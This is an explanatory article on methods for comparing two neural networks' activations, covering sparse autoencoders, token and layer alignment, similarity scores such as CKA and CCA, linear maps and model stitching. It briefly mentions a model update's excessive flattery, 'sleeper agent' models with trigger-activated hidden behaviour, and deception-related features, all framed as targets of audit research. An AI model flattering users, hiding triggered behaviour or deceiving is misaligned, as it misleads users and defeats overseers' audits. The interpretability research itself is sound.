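# Comparing two neural networks' activations on the same inputs to see which relies on more interpretable information

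## The question and what answering it requires

An artificial neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Two networks can produce the same outputs through quite different activations. For example, two networks that sort photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious ones might agree on every photograph anyone has tried. The activations behind one network's decisions might track the mole's width and the raggedness of its border, which a dermatologist could name and measure, while those behind the other's track patterns of pixels that nobody has a word for. The outputs would not reveal this difference, but comparing the activations might. The methods for trying this come from interpretability research, the part of machine learning that tries to describe the inner workings of networks in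 terms people can understand.

The simplest use for such a comparison is choosing between models. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, points out that a good test score does not show that a network has learned an adequate solution. Test sets rarely cover everything a network will meet in use, and they can reward it for exploiting biases in the data. If two models score alike but one bases its decisions on properties people can name, a reviewer can at least check whether an expert would look at those same properties.

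Comparing models could also help auditors of new models, because the tests people write cover only the risks they have thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) draws a parallel with software, where a programmer approving an update to a million lines of code reviews only the 50 lines that changed. An auditor who already knows one model could likewise concentrate on where the new one differs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that such a comparison might have exposed the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release. Researchers who study training methods also need comparisons. Räuker and colleagues cite work in which compressing a network left it with more interpretable neurons and almost the same performance, which takes a comparison with the original network to establish.

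### Activations, directions and features

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually passes them through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A single coordinate of a layer's output is called a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. If a layer has three units and they output 0.2, 0 and 1.7 for one photograph, then (0.2, 0, 1.7) is that photograph's activation vector at that layer. Running a hundred photographs through the network and stacking the vectors gives an activation matrix with a hundred rows and three columns. Comparing two networks starts with one such matrix from each. The rows of both matrices represent the same inputs in the same order, but the columns do not correspond, and one matrix may have many more columns than the other.

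A direction is a weighted combination of units that researchers treat as one axis in the space of activations. The standard example comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" acts as a direction for gender, although no single unit has to represent gender. Such analogies don't always work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of them on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

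A feature is a direction meant to correspond to one property of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, concede that the term is hard to define satisfactorily. Cat and car look like two features and "cat plus car" looks like a mixture, but it is difficult to turn that intuition into a rule. *Toy Models of Superposition* also does not require that people understand a feature, since a network that predicts protein shapes may have learned some chemical structure that no chemist has described. This matters when comparing interpretability, because a network could have tidy features that mean nothing to any person. Some properties also do not lie along a single line. Lee and colleagues list language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle.

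Features often share units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a unit is called polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall a similar case in the brain, where a neuron famous for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

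One cause of polysemantic units is misalignment. The architecture fixes the axes, but training determines the feature directions, which need not line up with them. Another is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colours. Two units store three features, with red along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), evenly spaced around a circle. Different colours can then give the same activation vector. For example, (1/3, 0) could be a dark red, with one third of full red and nothing else, or a salmon, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. This ambiguity disappears if no more than two of the three features are ever active together, so superposition works best for features that are rarely active.

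A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here d₁ to dₙ are the feature directions, c is a constant vector, and each f is zero or a positive number giving the strength of its feature on this input. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, so most of the f's are zero. In the colour example, a dictionary of red, green and blue can reconstruct (1/3, 0) exactly either as dark red, with a total strength of 1/3, or as salmon, with a total strength of 7/3. The penalty favours dark red, which is correct only if the colours are sparse.

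The method works on large models but doesn't capture everything in their activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Some features had an obvious meaning, such as one that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a comparison that looks only at the features would miss up to 35% of it.

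### Four requirements

To conclude that one network relies on more interpretable information than another, an investigator has to match the networks' activations, translate between their coordinate systems, score how interpretable the information is, and show that each network relies on it.

Matching means pairing each row of one activation matrix with the row for the same piece of input in the other. For two image classifiers this is mostly a matter of record-keeping. Language models are harder to match because two of them may split the same sentence into different tokens, and their tenth layers may not perform the same function. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about features as directions has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. If an investigator compares an early layer of one network with a late layer of another, any difference in interpretability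 may come from the depth of the layers rather than the networks themselves.

Translation is necessary because the axes of a layer can be arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word vectors. If you multiply every vector by an invertible matrix M and apply the inverse of M to the weights that follow, every unit changes but the outputs stay the same. A unit-by-unit comparison of the two versions would show a difference between networks that compute the same thing. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such a change of axes would generally alter the outputs, so their units are more plausibly the natural parts to examine, though even there features often don't line up with units. The usual remedies are linear maps, which predict one network's activations from the other's, and scores such as CKA, which measure how closely the similarities between inputs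 in one network match those in the other and don't change when the axes are rotated.

Scoring requires a measure that treats both networks alike, such as an explanation score, which is based on how well a short description of a unit lets someone predict when it is active. But any score depends on the vocabulary the investigator chooses. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Simple linear readouts of its activations told black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but readouts trained to separate "my" discs from "your" discs reached 99%. The less fitting labels made the same network look far less interpretable than it was.

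Activations carry information when someone can read a property of the input out of them, and a network relies on that information when altering it in the activations changes the output. Räuker and colleagues warn that a successful readout does not show that the network uses the information. Templeton and colleagues, discussing features related to deception, similarly distinguish knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Testing for reliance therefore requires intervening on the activations. For example, if a unit serves to detect dogs, removing it should make the network worse at recognising dogs.

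A failure in any one of these steps makes the verdict unreliable, even if the others are done well. An investigator might match and translate the mole classifiers' activations correctly and find a direction in one of them that tracks how ragged the mole's border is almost perfectly. If removing that direction leaves every diagnosis unchanged, the most interpretable thing in the network plays no part in its decisions, and the ranking of the two networks may well reverse. An error in one step can also cause errors in another. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two networks at once, and found that the features exclusive to one network tended to be polysemantic and hard to interpret. Anyone who scored only those features would give the network a low score, which might be due more to the crosscoder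 than to the network.

### Four toy networks

Anyone can check a method by hand against four small toy networks. Each network takes two yes/no facts about an input, a and b, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so there are only four possible inputs. Each has a single layer worth examining.

| Network | Units in the layer |
|---|---|
| A | a, and b |
| B | (a+b)/√2, and (a−b)/√2 |
| C | 10a, and b |
| D | a only |

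Network A is easy to interpret because each unit represents one fact. In network B, both units mix the two facts, so neither has a simple description, but anyone can recover a and b from the pair. B is a small example of the change of coordinates that Elhage and colleagues describe. Its units are polysemantic without superposition, since B has as many units as facts. Network C differs from A only in the scale of one unit, and network D contains no information about b.

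Whether B is less interpretable than A depends on whether interpretability is a property of individual units or of the information in the layer as a whole. If it is a property of units, B is less interpretable. If it is a property of the layer's information, the two are equal, and translating B's axes back into A's removes nothing relevant to the comparison. The table doesn't show what information any of the four networks relies on, because the later layers determine what the output depends on.

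### From brain recordings to model diffing

Researchers were comparing networks through their activations on shared inputs before modern deep learning. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) responded to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued that nobody could determine whether two networks with different units represent their inputs in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell avoided matching units by computing the distance between every pair of activation vectors inside each network, then correlating the two sets of distances. They tested this on small networks trained to sort colour samples into five categories, with the light readings encoded in four different ways. Networks that shared an encoding but started from different random weights correlated above 0.87. Correlations across three of the encodings were still above 0.8, but those encodings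 already correlated with one another at about 0.6 or more, which explains some of the agreement.

*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) took the same approach in neuroscience, where the correspondence problem is worse because a channel in a brain scan has no obvious counterpart among the units of a computer model. For both the brain and the model, the method replaces the responses with a table of how much they differ between each pair of stimuli. The paper used these tables to relate scans of two visual areas of the brain to computational models of widely varying complexity.

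*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared individual units in four image classifiers of identical design, trained from different random starting points. Their accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%, about as close to the two mole classifiers as real networks come, though equal accuracy does not mean the same answer on every image. For each unit in one network, the researchers looked for the most correlated unit in another. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5; in the fourth, 92% had none. Part of the mismatch in the first two layers arose because the networks shared small subspaces but used different axes for them. A weighted sum of a few units, on average about five in the first layer and two or three in the second, predicted a unit in the other network nearly as well as a weighted sum of all the units in the layer. In the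 deeper layers such predictions worked poorly, and the researchers could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting had gone wrong.

The newest line of work is model diffing, which compares two models' internals to find what differs. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and its appeal to the hope of easier safety audits. They introduced the crosscoder, and most work since has compared a model with a further-trained version of itself, for example to study "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders to pairs of models with different architectures, and they stress that any claim about a difference presupposes that the two activation spaces are properly aligned. Model diffing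 picks up differences of every kind, and Anthropic cautions that a single comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may point to a meaningful risk. To rank two networks by how far they rely on interpretable information, someone still has to score the features for interpretability and test whether the outputs depend on them.

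## Matching inputs, tokens and layers

Before comparing two networks with different architectures, an investigator has to decide what counts as the same piece of input, which layers to compare and which activations to read from them. These decisions can change which network looks more interpretable.

### Tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it, and the model then computes one activation vector per token at each layer. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "algorithm", which one tokenizer cuts into "al", "go" and "rithm" and another into "alg" and "orithm". Jiralerspong and Bricken mention the year 1989, which can be a single token for one model and "198" plus "9" for another. Two models might therefore cut the sentence "The algorithm dates from 1989" like this:

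| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | The | al | go | rithm | dates | from | 1989 |
| Model B | The | alg | orithm | dates | from | 198 | 9 |

Matching tokens by position would pair "rithm" with "dates" and "from" with "198". Only the tokens in the first position would cover the same text. The mismatch would raise no error, because both models split the text into seven tokens.

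Jiralerspong and Bricken match the text itself with a method they call semantic window expansion. It moves through both lists of tokens at once:

1. Skip whitespace and special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text.
2. Compare the next token from each model. If the text is the same, as with "The", store the two activation vectors as a matched pair and move on.
3. If the text differs, add the next token to whichever side has the shorter text and compare again. "al" doesn't match "alg", so A's window grows to "algo". B's text is now shorter, so it grows to "algorithm", and then A's window grows to "algorithm" as well.
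4. Once the windows match, store only the activation vector of the last token in each (here "rithm" and "orithm") and continue after the windows.

The sentence ends up with five rows: "The", "algorithm", "dates", "from" and "1989". The last token is a sensible choice because, in these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. At "198", model B's activations are the same whether the year is 1989 or 1984. Still, Jiralerspong and Bricken only hope that the last activation captures the meaning of the whole window. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts the text wherever both tokenizers have a boundary and averages the activations within each span. This uses every token, but the average includes activations computed before the word was complete.

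Window expansion throws away the vectors for "al", "go", "alg" and "198". The loss is small in ordinary English. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to four models at once and found that 93% of windows held a single token from each. The number of stored rows equalled 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. *TiTok* (2025), which transfers fine-tuning from one language model to another, got worse results with the simpler method of keeping only one-to-one matches.

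Sometimes the windows never match, and the method stops and drops the rest of the text. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's tests on 1,000 texts, this happened to 8 texts for one pair of models and 9 for the other. Most of the failures were chat conversations with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji or the line-drawing symbols in program output. Ognev and colleagues, who capped windows at 16 tokens, had nine failures in about 11,500 chunks of mostly English text. Seven involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, and two involved 17-digit strings that some of the models split into single digits. The method would presumably fail far more often on a corpus of Khmer.

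Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that these gaps do little harm because the same features also appear in text that does align. This is plausible for a feature related to politics, which is common in ordinary prose, but less plausible for one that responds to emoji.

An investigator can avoid token alignment by using one row per text. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, read only the last token of each text. This works for any two tokenizers, and they also used it to compare English passages in one model with German translations in another. However, the matrix contains nothing about individual words.

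### Image grids

Two image networks can take the same photograph at different resolutions. If one mole classifier receives it at 512 × 512 pixels and the other at 224 × 224, the first may track how ragged the mole's border is, while the border is blurred in the smaller image. The difference would then come from the resizing rather than from what the networks learned.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers also divide a picture differently. A layer of a convolutional network outputs a spatial map, a grid with one number per unit at each position. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 turns a 224-pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and treats them as tokens. Patches 16 pixels wide give a 14 × 14 grid of tokens, often with an extra "class" token that has no location. One photograph therefore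 gives 49 rows of activations in the first network and 196 or 197 in the second.

Averaging over all positions gives one row per photograph but loses the locations. Dravid and colleagues keep the locations. They remove tokens that have no location, then enlarge the smaller grid to match the larger by interpolating between neighbouring cells. They did this for transformers with different patch sizes. It would also work for a convolutional map, although enlarging a 7 × 7 grid to 14 × 14 adds rows without adding information. Even at the same grid position, two networks' activations can depend on different parts of the image, because a unit in an early convolutional layer depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, while a transformer's patch token can depend on the whole image from the first layer.

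*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) crops evenly spaced patches from the photographs, resizes each crop to the resolution each network expects, and treats it as a separate input. This gives one row per crop for both ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. The networks had all been trained on cropped images, which matters because crops would be unusual inputs for a network trained only on whole photographs.

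### Layers

Researchers usually compare layers at equal relative depth, for example halfway through each network. Wolfram and Schein tested this on 24 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they used the activations to find the ten nearest neighbours of each of 2,048 web texts. They then counted how many of those neighbours were the same in a layer of another model. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours than other layers did.

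Matching layers by relative depth is only a rough rule. In one of their examples, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (31% of the way through the model) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (48%) agreed on seven of a text's ten neighbours. The rule fits worse when the models differ greatly in size. Between an 80-layer Llama model and a 32-layer Mistral model, the early layers matched almost one to one, while the larger model's middle layers corresponded to only a few of the smaller model's layers. Equal relative depth would pair layer 15 of the Llama model with layer 6 of the Mistral model, but its closest counterpart is probably nearer layer 15.

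Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a middle layer from each model, such as layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 36 for one pair. Using one layer per model saves a lot of computing, but a result from one depth may not hold at another. When Ognev and colleagues reconstructed one model's activations from another's features, they recovered 65% of the variance on average at about half depth and 60% at about 85% depth.

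Another option is to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This needs no assumption about depth, but it favours deep networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain that even unrelated layers have some similarity by chance, and the largest of many chance values tends to be higher than the largest of a few. For unrelated networks with M pairs of layers, the expected maximum is at most

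μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance similarity, σ reflects how much it varies and C is a constant. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while a 32-layer and a 42-layer network have 1,344, which makes the second term about a fifth larger.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the entire search many times with the rows of one network's matrices shuffled, so that the inputs no longer correspond. They count the real maximum as evidence only if it exceeds nearly all the maximums from the shuffled searches. Ranking networks by interpretability has a similar problem. If an investigator scores every layer and keeps each network's best score, the deeper network has more chances at a high score.

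### What to read in unlike architectures

The residual stream is a convenient place to read a transformer's activations. It is a running total to which each layer adds its output, and it carries information to later layers. Many other designs also have a residual stream, even if their layers work differently. Ognev and colleagues could therefore add Qwen3.5-2B to their comparison, although three of every four of its layers use a different kind of attention from standard transformers.

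A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many expert subnetworks. A single expert has no activations for the tokens sent elsewhere, so its matrix would have missing rows. The tokens it does receive are a selected sample, which could make its units look more specialised than units that process every token. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, avoided both problems by comparing the whole output of the third layer in a five-layer mixture-of-experts model and a five-layer ordinary one. They trained both models on the same data and with the same number of active parameters per token. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used models with about 130 million and 70 million parameters, so any difference between them could come from size as well as architecture.

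Recurrent and state-space models, such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size state that they update at each token. Transformers have no direct counterpart because they store separate vectors for each earlier token. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares Mamba with Pythia, a transformer, using the residual stream, which has 768 units in both models, rather than Mamba's state. Mamba has 24 blocks and Pythia has 12, so matching them by relative depth pairs every second Mamba block with one Pythia block.

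*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) shows how much a comparison can depend on where activations are read. Its original version reported 283 "selective" features in Mamba and 170 in a transformer, but the paper withdraws that comparison because the two sparse autoencoders had read activations of very different widths. When both read 256 units and had dictionaries of equal size, Mamba had 115 selective features and the transformer had 20. The ratio rose from under 2 to almost 6.

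### Scale

One network's activation vectors can be far longer than another's, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Across the four models that Ognev and colleagues compared, the median length varied by three orders of magnitude. When they selected features jointly by adding up the models' raw feature activations, one model, Gemma, supplied 93% of the total. After they divided each model's contribution by the length of its activations, every model supplied about 25%.

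Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply all the vectors from a network by one constant, chosen so that their median length becomes

√((d₁ + d₂)/2)

where d₁ and d₂ are the widths of the two layers, that is, their numbers of units. In one of their pairs the widths are 4,096 and 2,880, so the target is √3,488, or about 59.1. Suppose the median lengths were 200 in the first network and 2,000 in the second. The constants would then be about 0.295 and 0.0295. Before rescaling, a reconstruction that is off by 10% of the median length has a squared error of 400 in the first network and 40,000 in the second, so training would concentrate almost entirely on the second. After rescaling, the squared error is about 35 in both.

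Scaling both networks to the same target also matters, because scaling each to the square root of its own width would make the wider one count about 1.4 times as much.

The rule uses the median because a few vectors can be extremely long. In Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found some up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token, and they excluded any vector longer than twice the median from the training loss. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without such an exclusion, averaging over all tokens made almost any two words look identical, even random pairs, because a single early token dominated the average. The remedy was to leave out the first position.

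A single constant corrects only the overall scale, so in toy network C, whose units output 10a and b, a would still be weighted ten times as heavily as b.

### Choice of inputs

Two networks can look alike on one set of inputs and different on another. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with a version of it trained further to follow instructions. Corresponding layers were similar at every depth on web text, but the later layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction-following. Comparing the models only on web text would have suggested that the extra training changed little.

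Kondapaneni and colleagues tested a difference they knew in advance. They trained two networks to identify birds and pasted a small pink square onto some of the photographs. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a species of duck, so it helped to identify them. For the other, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it did not help. They then compared the networks on photographs in which every eider had a square. The first network had a concept for the square that they could not predict from the second network's activations. They could not have found this concept if the test photographs had no squares. Cropping the photographs also helped, because every whole photograph of an eider contained both the bird and the square, but not every crop did.

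The bias is likely to be worst if only one network trained on the kind of input in the comparison. For example, a language model trained on a lot of computer code may have separate features for loops and function names, while another model has one vague feature for odd punctuation. The ranking could reverse on court judgments. Mixing several kinds of text, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with equal parts web text and chat, makes the bias more likely to be noticed, but the average score then depends on the proportions of the mix. Reporting each kind separately is safer. For images, Kondapaneni and colleagues pool the photographs that either network assigns to a class, so that neither network's predictions alone determine the sample.

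The number of inputs also affects the comparison. Gröger and colleagues show that, for many similarity scores, the similarity expected by chance rises as a layer gets wider relative to the number of inputs. Dravid and colleagues, who match individual units, found that the matches became more stable as they added data, and settled on about 10 million tokens for text and 50,000 images. They also tested whether computer-generated images could replace real ones. The generated images yielded about 93% as many matches, but only about 80% of the matches found with either set were found with both.

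### What a comparison should report

- **Inputs:** the dataset, the number of inputs, whether each network trained on similar data, and separate results for each kind of input.
- **Text alignment:** the matching rule, the token that represents each window, and the amount and kind of text lost.
- **Image alignment:** the resolution each network received and the method for matching positions.
- **Layers:** the layer number and relative depth in each network, the reason for choosing them, and a shuffled baseline if the choice came from a search.
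- **Reading point:** the exact quantity read from each network and its width.
- **Scale:** the rescaling rule and any tokens or outliers left out.
- **Models:** total and active parameters and the amount of training data, so that readers can separate the effect of architecture from that of size.
- **Robustness:** whether the ranking stays the same at another depth and on another dataset.

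## Similarity scores and linear translation between whole layers

Once the rows match, the investigator has two activation matrices, X from one network and Y from the other. A whole-layer similarity score reduces them to a single number. Different scores often give conflicting results for the same two layers, largely because they are invariant to different changes of coordinates.

The formulas here apply after the investigator has subtracted each column's average from its entries, so that every column sums to zero. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

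### Four scores and what they ignore

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method from neuroscience, correlates the two networks' distances D(i, j) between pairs of inputs:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(D_X(i, j), D_Y(i, j)) over all pairs i < j

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compares the distances with a rank correlation, so only their order affects the score. It defines the distance between two activation vectors as one minus their correlation, which rotating the axes can change. With straight-line distances, neither rotating the axes nor multiplying the whole layer by a constant would change the score.

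Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for shared directions. It finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly, and records their correlation as ρ₁. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer, with p units, has no directions left. A common summary is the average:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ)/p

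A CCA score stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold. One variant, SVCCA, first drops the directions with little variance. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one matrix as closely as possible onto the other:

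d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

Here R can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually rescale both matrices first so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, which puts the distance between 0 and 2.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most widely used of the four:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that this sum can also be calculated by comparing inputs. Each network has a table of dot products between its activations on every pair of inputs, and multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives the same number. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA.

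The next table shows whether each method's result changes when someone transforms one network's activations. It includes two translation methods, linear regression and unit matching, for comparison.

| Method | Rotate the axes | Rescale the whole layer | Rescale each unit separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distances) | No | No | Yes |
| Mean CCA | No | No | No |
| Procrustes (rescaled matrices) | No | No | Yes |
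| Linear CKA | No | No | Yes |
| Linear regression, predicting network | No | No | No |
| Linear regression, predicted network | No | No | Yes |
| One-to-one unit matching | Yes | No | No |

Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why a similarity score should not ignore all invertible linear maps, even though a later layer can undo any of them. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a score that ignores all such maps generally comes out the same whatever the activations are. CCA is such a score, so an investigator would learn nothing by using it to compare two 4,096-unit layers on 2,000 texts. Second, scale carries information, since networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on which directions have the largest variance.

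Kornblith and colleagues point out that a similarity score unchanged by rotations and by rescalings of individual axes is also unchanged by every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, a rescaling of each axis and another rotation.

### The scores on the toy networks

Toy network A outputs two facts, a and b. Network B outputs a rotated mixture of them, C outputs 10a and b, and D outputs only a. Over the four possible inputs, centring turns a into (−½, −½, ½, ½) and b into (−½, ½, −½, ½). The squared entries in each of these columns add up to 1, and their dot product is 0.

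For A, XᵀX therefore has 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √2. For C the diagonal is 100 and 1, which gives √10001. The nonzero dot products between A's columns and C's are 10 and 1, and their squares add up to 101:

CKA(A, C) = 101/(√2 · √10001) = 101/√20002 ≈ 0.714

Network D has only one column, so the other two calculations are shorter:

CKA(A, D) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

CKA(C, D) = 100/√10001 ≈ 0.99995

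CKA(A, B) is exactly 1, because B is a rotated (and reflected) version of A. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Pair | RSA | Mean CCA | Procrustes distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.87 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.714 |
| A and D | 0.50 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.707 |
| C and D | 0.87 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

CKA barely distinguishes a network that has rescaled a fact from one that has lost a fact. The CKA score between C and D is also close to 1. A direction's influence on CKA grows with its variance, and in C the variance of a is 100 times that of b, so losing b barely changes the score. In a mole classifier, border raggedness could easily lie along a low-variance direction. A copy of the network without that direction would then score as almost identical to the original.

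Mean CCA gives every pair a perfect score, even A and D, because it averages over the narrower layer's directions and D has only one. RSA does better, but its score of 0.87 for C and D is still high for two networks that differ by half of the available information.

CKA can also be very low when two networks carry the same information. For example, a network that outputs a and 10b devotes one unit to each fact, as C does, but its CKA with C is 200/10001, or about 0.02. Copying a unit has the same effect as rescaling it, so a network with 100 copies of a and one of b gets exactly the same CKA scores as C. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push CKA to zero. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise also lowers CKA between otherwise identical activations.

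### Linear maps and matched units

A linear map predicts one network's activations from the other's. Its overall success is the share of variance it explains:

R²(X from Y) = 1 − min ‖X − YM‖² / ‖X‖²

where M can be any matrix of the right shape. Unlike the four scores, R² depends on the direction of prediction. Network A predicts D perfectly, but D predicts only half of A's variance. Looking at the facts one at a time makes the difference plainer still. A linear map recovers b perfectly from C and not at all from D, so regression separates the two networks that CKA confuses.

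The whole-layer R² can still mislead. D explains 100/101 of C's variance, about 99%, but misses b completely. It is safer to also report R² for individual units, or for properties the investigator can name.

When a layer has as many units as there are inputs, a linear map from it can fit anything, so researchers have to score the map on inputs they did not use for fitting. Wu and Khosla fit both an unrestricted map and one limited to rotations and reflections, which has less freedom to fit noise. R² can drop because one network has learned a fact the other has not, but also because some of its units output something close to random noise, which the other network can't predict.

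Matching single units one to one is stricter than fitting a linear map. Li and colleagues did this with four image classifiers, and some researchers call units with counterparts across several networks "Rosetta neurons". A common rule accepts a pair only if each unit is the other's most correlated unit. Under this rule, A and C match perfectly because correlation ignores scale, while only one of A's units has a match in D. B has no matches with A because each of B's units correlates equally strongly with a and b (absolute correlation 0.71). Matches are useful for interpretability work because one description of a unit can serve for both networks.

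### Model stitching

A linear map might explain 95% of the variance and miss exactly the part that matters to the later layers. Model stitching checks this by running the combined network. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, describe the procedure that Bansal and colleagues used in 2021:

1. Take the early layers of one network, the sender, and the later layers of another, the receiver.
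2. Insert a small trainable layer between them, usually little more than a linear map.
3. Freeze both networks and train only the inserted layer, called the stitch.
4. Compare the accuracy of the stitched network with that of the receiver on its own. If it is at least as high, the two networks count as compatible at that layer.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied the idea to pairs of language models from the same family. They fitted one map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's and another to do the reverse, with a penalty if the two maps failed to undo each other. They didn't train either map on the final task. The table gives the resulting loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

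| Pair (smaller, larger) | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

A model stitched from the early layers of GPT-2 small and the later layers of GPT-2 medium predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small does. The Gemma models are less compatible. Feeding the smaller into the larger raises the larger model's loss by 39%. Chen and colleagues also translated activations from the smaller model to the larger and back again, and lost less than 1% in all three pairs. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because the larger model's layers are wider. Almost any linear map into a wider space can be undone, and the training rewarded maps that undo each other.

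The same maps can translate individual directions, or a whole sparse autoencoder, from one model to the other. An investigator could then describe both models with one set of features. But a sparse autoencoder translated from the smaller model covers only as many independent directions in the larger model as the smaller one has units, so it would miss whatever the larger model represents in other directions. When Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make a model answer in a given language, the transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others, which an average score would hide.

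Smith and colleagues raise a serious objection to stitching as a test of shared information. They trained one network to classify handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to classify the background colour of images with random digits. They then used images in which each digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. The colour network could be stitched into the digit network at every layer they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

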